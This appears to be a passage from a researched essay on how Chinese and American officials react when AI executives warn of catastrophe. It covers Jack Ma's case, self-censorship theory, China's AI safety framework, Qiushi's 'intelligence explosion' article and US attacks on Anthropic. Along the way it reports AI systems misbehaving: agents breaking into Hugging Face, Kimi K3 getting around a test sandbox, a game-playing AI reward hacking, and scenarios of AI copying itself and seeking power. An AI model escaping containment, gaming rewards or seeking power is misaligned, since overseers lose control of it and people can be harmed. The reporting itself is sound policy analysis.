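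In April the agency prohibited the $2 billion sale in a one-line statement that did not elaborate on its reasons, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). By September Manus was independent again under its founding team, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported. The founders got into trouble over a sale, not for warning about AI. But the case shows other founders that an office in Singapore offers little protection to someone who answers a summons to Beijing.

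Detention is the harshest measure. In national security cases, Chinese law allows the police to hold a suspect for up to six months outside the ordinary jail system, under "residential surveillance at a designated location". Prosecutors can also charge a critic with something unrelated to his criticism. Ren Zhiqiang, the retired chairman of a state-owned property company, circulated an essay in early 2020 that seemed to call Xi a clown. That September a court sentenced him to 18 years for corruption. Insulting the country's leader is far more dangerous than warning about AI, so Ren's case shows the worst that can happen to a businessman but is little guide to what would probably happen to an executive who gave such a warning.

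### Jack Ma's speech and what followed

A closer precedent is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. In October 2020, his other big company, Ant Group, was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares in the largest stock market listing yet. Ant ran the Alipay payment app and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. On 24 October, Ma told a financial forum in Shanghai that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops, and he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a club for the elderly. He said China had no systemic financial risk because it had no real financial system.

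Nine days later, four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. That day officials also published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant kept only about 2% of its loans on its own books. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing the regulators' meeting and the changed rules.

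Ma stayed out of public view until 20 January 2021, when he addressed a group of rural teachers by video. That April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan that July. On 17 February 2025 he reappeared in the front row at Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs in Beijing, where the two men shook hands. Several business leaders gave speeches, but Ma did not. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also attended.

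The speech very likely contributed to the halting of the listing. The securities regulator had approved the Shanghai share sale only three days before Ma spoke. That November, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed officials as saying that Xi was furious about the speech and personally decided to stop the listing.

On the other hand, regulators could have worried about Ant whatever its founder said, because it was a giant lender with so little of its own money at stake. The fine on Alibaba concerned conduct that rivals had complained about for years. In April 2021 the same regulator opened a similar case against Meituan, a delivery company, with no comparable speech to explain it. Officials probably wanted to rein in Ant already, and the speech probably affected when and how harshly they did so. No official has named the speech as the reason, and the authorities never announced a criminal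 charge against Ma.

Ma's case is an awkward precedent for AI warnings because he complained that regulators worried too much about risk, which is almost the opposite of warning about loss of control. But he also told officials in public that their policy was wrong when his company needed their approval. An AI company needs official approval every time it has a new model to register.

### How vague limits make people censor themselves

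No official explained what Ma had done wrong, so other founders had to guess. Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese language and literature, thinks this kind of vagueness is deliberate. His 2002 essay *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, available from ChinaFile, contrasted China with the Soviet Union, which published handbooks of forbidden phrases. The Chinese authorities left writers and editors to judge the risk for themselves. Link compared the authorities to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier, which rarely moves and whose "constant silent message is 'You yourself decide'". Years later he told an audience in Taiwan that the idea came from his own unease when talking to Party officials (Taipei Times, 2024).

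Link argued that a vague accusation frightens more people than a precise one, because anyone who doesn't know why a colleague got into trouble has to consider that he may be doing the same thing. A vague accusation also makes each person give up more. After China arrested two scholars in 2001, a young professor who studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, canceled a research trip. She did not think her topic was sensitive, but she canceled because she had no idea which topics were.

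An AI executive could reason the same way. If the CAC published a rule against estimating the chance of human extinction, executives could obey it and still talk about AI agents that break into computer systems. Without such a rule, anything they say about catastrophe carries some unknown risk, and they lose very little by leaving the subject out of a speech.

Link observed that unclear rules, besides deterring people, let leaders choose a target for private reasons and still appear to be applying the law. It would therefore be difficult to tell, even afterward, that an executive had been punished for warning about AI risk.

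Link's evidence is mostly stories about people he knew, and he admitted that self-censorship is hard to measure. In some of his examples, people were more afraid than they needed to be. In MCLC's *long shadows of Chinese blacklists*, he recalls a student who turned down an internship at Human Rights Watch, although he had told her it would not ruin her future.

Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid later tested parts of the argument in *Amplifying Silence* (2012). They observed that formal punishment, prison and violence touched far fewer than 1% of Chinese journalists and lawyers, and used interviews with both professions to find out what restrained the rest. They found that people shared stories about colleagues who had gone too far and inferred the limits from them. Stern and Hassid called these stories "control parables". Ma's story is an obvious candidate among technology founders, though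 they may not agree on its moral. Some may conclude that they should never criticize regulators, others only that they should wait until the shares have been sold.

Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 scholars of China for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020). About 9% said the authorities had invited them "to tea", a euphemism for a warning interview, in the previous ten years, and 5% had had difficulty getting a visa. Yet roughly 70% thought self-censorship was a concern in their field. Link would predict such a gap. But the respondents who thought so had not necessarily censored themselves, and scholars with jobs abroad risk less than a founder whose company is in Beijing.

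The most important evidence against a simple version of Link's theory is *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could delete them, and later checked which had disappeared. Criticizing the government did not make a post much more likely to be deleted, but content that might bring people together to act offline did, even when the post supported the government. If censors still worked this way, a gloomy forecast about AI would be fairly safe, but a call for AI workers to strike would not. However, the data predate the campaign against negative emotions by more than a decade, and they describe ordinary users, who, unlike AI executives, don't need a regulator to approve their next product.

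### No known punishment for warning of catastrophe

As of early December 2026, no public report described the Chinese authorities punishing a sitting AI executive for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. All known measures against AI companies and their staff concerned technology, data, or the sale of a company.

Officials may not mind executives talking about catastrophic risk. Their own guidance includes loss of control, and a founder who politely echoed it might be in no danger. The lack of cases of punishment fits this explanation, but it would also fit if executives had stayed silent rather than risk being punished. To estimate the danger, we would need to know how many Chinese executives had spoken as bluntly as Amodei and what happened to them.

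A real case might also stay hidden. Link knew a government critic who was threatened while visiting her mother in China. One condition was that she not reveal the threats, and she was still obeying it after she returned to the West. If an official warned an executive over tea, the executive would have similar reasons to keep quiet, and his company would have commercial reasons as well. If the government acted openly, it would probably cite data security or investment rules, and outsiders would argue about its motive, as they still do in Ma's case.

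## What do Chinese officials and AI executives say about catastrophe?

Jensen Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia, said on 14 September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom. He spoke at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, on the same day that Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry both attacked Amodei's essay. IT之家 reported his remarks to its Chinese readers, including his view that the Chinese are far more realistic.

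Huang was arguing against the American warnings. Trump phoned him on stage during the session, and Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, described the two men as increasingly clear in rejecting doomerism. Huang dismissed a 10% risk of extinction as made up, according to 虎嗅's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), though he supported outside evaluation of AI labs, similar to a financial audit. The next day, at a Salesforce event, he said the industry needed no new safety laws, IT之家 reported. Nvidia sells chips to the labs that Amodei wants to slow down, so Huang had a commercial interest in the question too.

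Taken literally, his claim about China is wrong. On 4 July Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University and head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum there that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct "has always existed". The news site Guancha put the remark in its headline. Four days before Huang spoke, the website of a Party newspaper carried a Global Times report on three researchers at the American company Anthropic who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline, which David Cowhig translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), called this a "Doomsday Warning".

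Huang may have been thinking of the people he does business with. His claim is much more accurate for the heads of Chinese AI companies than for officials, who have been writing about loss of control over AI since 2024.

### Three versions of a safety framework

The clearest official statements are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that experts first drew up in 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the wording through the first two versions.

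A Chinese policy document from September 2024 said it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and sought external power. Such a system might compete with humans for control. American researchers had been describing a similar scenario for years, and the document appeared two years before Amodei's essay.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, described a more abrupt scenario, in which AI might go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it started gathering resources and power. It also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. So by the time Huang spoke, a Chinese regulator had already published a reference to threats to human survival,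 though only in a commentary that few people outside the field would read.

The third version came out in September 2026, in English as well as Chinese. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks the drafters were clearly aiming at Western readers. They wrote that AI had demonstrated a "self-accelerating trend", and that the question of whether this could exceed human control called for attention and vigilance. In 2024 they had described such a trend as something that might happen one day. They now thought it had begun, but still didn't propose slowing it.

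Officials have also begun to turn the general worry into instructions for companies. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws. Developers have to get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from an agent's bad behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. A company could comply without anyone there believing in an AI takeover, because many of the tools engineers would use to prevent one are also needed to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files.

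### The spy chief's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on AI in a government outlet on 13 September, a day after Amodei's. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Chen listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) described this threat as an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power.

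Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious dangers to China's critical information infrastructure. He worried at least as much about what hostile people could do with AI as about what AI might do by itself. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI will help people tear society apart before any rogue agent can.

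A Chinese executive could not safely borrow every part of this. Chen can write that AI threatens the regime because protecting the regime is his job. If the founder of a chatbot company said the same about his own product, he would be inviting the security services to take an interest in it. For him, a remark about the distant extinction of the species might well be the less dangerous of the two. (Nobody seems to have tried either.)

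### Xi's formula, and the talks with Trump

Xi prefers to say that AI must stay under human control. When he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", according to the English version in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

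In the same speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later a commentator on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, explained that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. The risks the commentator listed were biased algorithms, filter bubbles and data abuse, none of which is a catastrophe in the sense used here.

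Xi used the formula at his two autumn meetings with Trump. At the Washington summit in late September, he told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control", according to Thorbecke. The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump was by then calling the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry had complained about fearmongering on 14 September. Asked about Trump's new term on 26 September, it said that it attached importance to the term and respected it (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)).

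They met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little, as the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) pointed out in *Trump on superintelligence*. It did repeat the formula that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke noted in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*.

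Kanchwala writes in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not appear to have met on AI in Shenzhen, and that it is unclear whether the dialogue and the incident channel are working. Thorbecke is skeptical of the channel because it only helps after something has gone wrong. She also recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair.

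"Under human control" is a convenient phrase because it implies that people could lose control of AI but doesn't describe what would happen next or limit what anyone does. A government can promise to keep AI under human control while building it as fast as possible, which is roughly what Xi's horse metaphor describes.

Lower-ranking officials repeat the phrase in the same way. On 1 December *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran an article by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, that opens with Xi's words from July. Zhang lists "system loss of control" as a risk alongside hallucinating models, misused data and deepfakes, then discusses safety tests, audit trails and who is responsible for what. He does not mention human extinction.

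### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

The strongest official statement so far appeared in a *Qiushi* article on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The article discussed a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves itself becomes vastly more capable in a short time. It said AI could then develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival.

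According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Party uses *Qiushi* to tell its members how to think about policy. If its editors print that AI could threaten human survival, a provincial official can repeat the claim without much worry, and presumably an executive can too.

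Others see less significance in the article, because it may represent the journal's own view rather than a decision by the leadership, and because it did not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take its key term, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, whereas the usual translation of "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸. The article's warning about human survival does not depend on which term it uses.

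Earlier pieces that year on *Qiushi*'s website and in its sister journal show how far the November article departed from the normal line. The closest precedent is a commentary by Zhong Yan, published on the *Qiushi* website on 24 July, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips. He cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had told the 2025 Shanghai conference that the chance of AI escaping control completely was 10% to 20%. After presenting the skeptics' views, Zhong concluded that more and more people saw loss of control as a "real" risk and no longer as science fiction. The commentary appeared seven weeks before Huang called a similar probability of extinction a fabrication.

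Zhong wanted governance to move faster and the world's leading AI companies to proceed with caution and add the necessary guardrails, but he did not want anyone to give up on AI. He blamed the United States. He wrote that it left too much to the market and paid too little attention to safety, and that the OpenAI incident proved this.

Other writers in the Party's press have taken the opposite view. In June *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a journal from *Qiushi*'s publisher, published an essay in which Yang Jianlei insisted that AI is a tool, not a second mind. Yang called panic about machines replacing humans a fog of misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgment if nobody cleared it up. An executive who read only Yang would conclude that alarm about AI was a political mistake.

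This evidence suggests that the November article did more to raise the standing of an existing idea than to change policy. The regulator's commentators had already mentioned human survival, and Zhong had already called loss of control real. The article was new in bringing the two together in *Qiushi* itself, days before a summit. Two weeks later, Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy, returned to the milder list in *People's Daily*. He would probably have picked up a new line if *Qiushi* had announced one, although two weeks is not long and he may have finished his draft before the issue came out.

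### What company figures have said

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. The nearest thing to a warning from him is a 2026 research paper he co-wrote, which Thorbecke reports "bluntly warns" that the behavior of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". His name gives the statement some weight because he is the most famous founder in Chinese AI. But papers like this are written for engineers, and in computer security "untrusted" is an ordinary label for any program that should run in isolation, so the wording doesn't necessarily imply a view on the future of humanity.

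Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, China's best-known AI lab, was more outspoken in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a state-backed event attended by officials and journalists. Reuters reported that he was enthusiastic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said AI might begin to displace workers within five to ten years and could take over most of the work people do within ten to twenty. He thought technology companies would then have to act as society's defenders. His warning was about jobs, as many of Amodei's are, and he did not ask DeepSeek or anyone else to slow down.

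Chinese and American executives differ most in tone on self-improving AI. Amodei wants the law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Zhipu has said that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The Chinese government's own framework warns about this process, which both companies were presenting as a goal or as ordinary engineering.

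This may be because they don't expect it to have terrible results. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person, but not yet in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Someone with those beliefs would look forward to a self-training model as a cheaper way to do research. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has another explanation for part of the difference. She argues that Chinese labs are further along with self-improvement than many in the West realize, partly because their researchers describe it in other terms. If so, a foreigner who searches Chinese interviews for the usual English phrases will miss some of what the speakers think, and perhaps some of their worries.

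Eric Xu of Huawei said that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel the risks. Some of those risks may have arrived. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute (The Straits Times). The incident did far less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but it involved the same type of behavior.

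Chinese companies have gone further in signed commitments than in speeches. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories made a voluntary promise to set their own thresholds for intolerable severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They agreed to set up safety teams, have people attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety, but the domestic commitments include no promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks are too high.

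An executive who signs such a document takes little political risk, because others sign it too and, if the document is domestic, a body that officials approve of has invited him to sign. He would take much more risk if he explained in an interview which disaster his safety team was there to prevent.

### An investor in Singapore and an adviser in Hong Kong

Zhang Hongjiang is the best counterexample to Huang among people with a business background. He was chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, in 2018, and is now a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. In September 2026 he gave an interview to the Chinese business outlet Yicai at a forum in Singapore. Yicai Global's article about it, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, appeared on 29 September, two weeks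 after the Foreign Ministry's remark about fearmongering.

The Hugging Face incident alarmed Zhang because nobody had designed the model to do harm. He said developers should start "today" to put more energy and money into testing whether models are reliable and secure, rather than into expanding what they can do. He compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research money now goes to safety. He thought AI would be harder to control, because satellites and seismographs can detect a nuclear test, while a model is only software and the companies building it want to win a market.

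He also rejected the standard objection that if one country pauses, another will catch up. He said this thinking was wrong for AI and that "national interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival". That statement is stronger than anything in the official documents. It is also stronger in one respect than Amodei's essay, since Amodei would slow down only by the length of America's lead. A Chinese business outlet published Zhang's remarks in English, and there is no sign that he got into trouble afterward. But he no longer runs a company that needs the CAC to register its models, he was speaking abroad, and he blamed no government by name.

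Gao Wen gave nearly the opposite answer. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy, so he is much closer to the government than Zhang. "Development is paramount," he told a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as Kanchwala reported on 3 December. He did not think regulators should hold back progress over any single worry. The panel was in effect replying to Amodei and Altman, who had both said by then that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage.

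However, Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. People who worry about loss of control are concerned about the same systems, so he disagreed with Amodei mainly about whether to slow down other AI development before such systems exist, and less about which systems are dangerous.

Two other academics on the panel were also more concerned than the headline suggested. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted mandatory reporting of incidents. But he said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. That sounds like a reference to Amodei and Altman.

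### Naming a danger and asking for restraint

The remarks differ most in what the speakers asked for:

| Speaker | Position | Setting | Human extinction? | Slower development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder of DeepSeek | Technical paper for engineers | No | No |
| Chen Deli | Senior researcher, DeepSeek | State-backed conference in Wuzhen | No, loss of work | No |
| Eric Xu | Rotating chairman of Huawei | Reporters at a company event | No | No, perhaps faster |
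| *Qiushi* article | Party theory journal | Officials and Party members | Yes | No |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, head of a safety institute | Diplomatic forum in Beijing | Yes | Asked for human control |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Investor, former chief executive | Forum in Singapore | Yes, "future survival" | Yes, safety before capability |
| Gao Wen | Laboratory director, state adviser | University forum in Hong Kong | No | No |

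The mentions of extinction come from a professor, an investor and the Party's own journal. The two people who run large companies don't mention it, and Chen Deli, the only other company employee, talked about work. This is a small sample of a large industry, and a founder may have said something bolder in private or in a long Chinese podcast. Still, these mild statements are the ones people usually cite to show that Chinese companies take the danger seriously.

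Warning of catastrophe in official terms appears to be politically safe. Xi does it, the regulator does it every September, and since November anyone can cite *Qiushi*. Calls for developers to hold back are rarer. Zhang made the plainest one, and he addressed it to every country.

Nobody in the table criticized Chinese policy. Amodei regularly tells his own government that its laws are inadequate. To make a similar criticism, a Chinese founder would have to say that Beijing's drive to put AI into every industry was moving too fast to be safe. This would be a complaint about the state's judgment, as Jack Ma's speech was. Quoting Xi on human control would only partly protect the founder, because Xi also wants AI to advance quickly.

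A founder could ask for something narrower, such as a limit on systems that rewrite their own goals. Gao Wen, a state adviser, would agree with him. But the limit might also apply to the founder's own next model, especially if he worked at Zhipu.

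## How have American politicians attacked executives' warnings?

Vice President JD Vance criticized talk of AI safety nineteen months before Amodei published his slowdown essay. On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, he told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

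Vance named no executive and spent much of the speech on European regulation. He did rebuke AI leaders for talking about replacing workers, saying that they "really miss the point" (reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he also conceded that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". But he said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company, a suspicion that Trump's allies have repeated ever since.

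### Clark, Sacks and Amodei's reply

Eight months later, one of Trump's advisers directed that suspicion at Anthropic. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley, California. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who is scared of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and sees a pile of clothes. When people turn the light on AI, he said, they instead find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

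Clark called himself an optimist about the technology but also "deeply afraid", and he gave several reasons. Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, though he said his argument did not depend on whether it was really self-aware. He recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI in which an AI playing a boat-racing game never finished the race, because it could score more by repeatedly circling through the same barrel and setting itself on fire. Clark thought a modern chatbot trained to be "helpful" posed the same problem, because its designers also reward something that only roughly matches what they want. He also said that AI systems were beginning to write parts of their successors' code.

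His proposals were mild. He wanted the public to "force us" to share economic data, watch for harm to users' mental health, and publish details of misaligned systems. But he also predicted that a crisis would surely come, and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Someone who already distrusted Anthropic could read this as its lobbying plan.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He also blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Two weeks earlier, California had enacted SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. The law requires the largest AI developers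 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He did not withdraw anything Clark had said, and he listed "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the company's duties. But most of his reply was about how much he and the administration had in common. He strongly agreed with recent remarks by Vance, pointed to a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, and said that everyone wanted America to keep its lead. He also said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

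He also had to respond to the accusation that Anthropic's models were politically biased. 404 Media summed up his statement in the headline *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks had made no explicit threat, but the chief executive of a large company had answered a post about his co-founder's talk with a long public assurance that he was on the government's side.

Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply barely addressed whether Clark was right about AI. By early 2026, some of Sacks's own colleagues seemed to think Clark might be right. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* observed that the "doomer industrial complex" Sacks had once mocked now included a growing number of federal agencies and Trump officials. In a letter urging a pause, Senator Sanders quoted the head of the CIA as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". It is therefore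 hard to attribute the attacks of the previous autumn simply to disbelief in the danger.

### The White House memo

Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September 2026 attacked several executives at once. Fear of AI was by then a major issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections, according to *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026). Ten days later, the president's allies were focusing on Anthropic's CEO. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on a memo then circulating inside the White House, and attributed it to an unnamed political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there.

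The memo was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how charity can do the most good. Many of its members work on AI safety, and others on global poverty or animal welfare. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser also mentioned veganism, abortion, rights for digital minds and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, without directly tying any of them to Amodei.

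The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. Daniela's husband once ran a philanthropy that funded AI safety work. The memo called these connections "The Anthropic knot". Some of them are real, but both Amodeis deny belonging to the movement, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, says it is "not a theme of the organization".

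None of this, including a brother-in-law's work in philanthropy, bears on whether AI could escape human control. The adviser could reasonably reply that officials should know if most of their warnings come from one small social circle, since people who read the same essays may share the same mistakes. The reference to shrimp does little to support that point.

The memo's intended reader matters more than its arguments. Amodei could answer Trump's posts because they were public, but the adviser wrote the memo with Trump in mind, and Amodei would have had no chance to reply if someone hadn't given it to Axios. Curi and Caputo also reported that some Anthropic staff had asked months earlier about a meeting between Amodei and the president. White House officials advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

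Even so, Amodei and other technology leaders attended a gathering with Trump at the White House in late September.

### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

On 29 September, five days after the story about the memo, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He then held a poll on Truth Social, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior". Stanciuc also reported that the document Trump posted carried his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Amodei.

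The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but not existing rules, contracts or grants. It doesn't change the legal definition, so SI means what federal law already calls AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. That definition seems to include spam filters. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a better one for Congress.

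Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's reporters, who saw the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Researchers already used "superintelligence" for the hypothetical AI that many of the warnings are about, and Sanders called for a ban on it at the start of December. Using the same name for all AI could make his proposal sound like a ban on chatbots.

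The order doesn't bind companies or private citizens. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but it describes no penalty for using the term. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that Congress would keep it too, except for systems that come close to deserving the new term. Even the State and Energy Departments were using both terms in December.

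The name has an obvious weakness as a way to calm people down. On 4 December Trump said he preferred the name because the technology is "not artificial, it's super", then added that the technology could at times be "too super" and called for some care, Giella reported.

### Moreno's letter

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, used the new term throughout a letter to Amodei on 5 October. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Moreno could not understand how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

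Moreno cited Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Amodei had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him", and had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Moreno presented these figures alongside the company's valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue. He concluded that Amodei's instinct was "to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse".

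Moreno also told Amodei to put more emphasis on how AI could improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security and defend against AI attacks, according to 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Moreno accepted that frontier AI has risks, but said that dealing with them does not require a pause.

Moreno's attack came closer than any other in this period to an official asking an executive to change his message. Neither Stan nor 李 reported any threat, and one senator cannot fine a company or block its share sale. But Moreno sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the securities regulator, and he wrote when Anthropic needed that regulator's approval, so the company may have felt pressure even without a threat.

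### "Please shut up"

By late October, irritation with AI executives had spread well beyond one senator, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up*. Lawmakers and White House advisers told her that AI leaders had become a serious political liability. She wrote that even officials who favor AI wished its founders would behave like the heads of other industries and just build their products safely. They complained that executives promise prosperity and predict doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

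The politicians she named have different complaints and are less united than the headline suggests. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, criticized how AI executives sell the technology's value to the public, saying they were "tripping over their own shoelaces." Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, was angry with Sam Altman for saying that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits. He thought Altman was too relaxed about harm. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wanted his party to campaign against the AI industry's political money and its data centers.

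Of the four politicians Curi quoted, only Moreno did anything like asking executives to stop warning about catastrophe. The two Democrats' public position was closer to distrusting the executives than to wanting them quiet. The evidence that Washington as a whole wants less of this talk therefore rests on people Curi did not name, though she may well have heard that view often.

Administration officials also criticized Anthropic for saying too little about safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Amodei didn't mention the incidents when he attended the September gathering with Trump. The company told officials about them on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. AI companies also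 complained that the government's procedure for reporting incidents was unclear.

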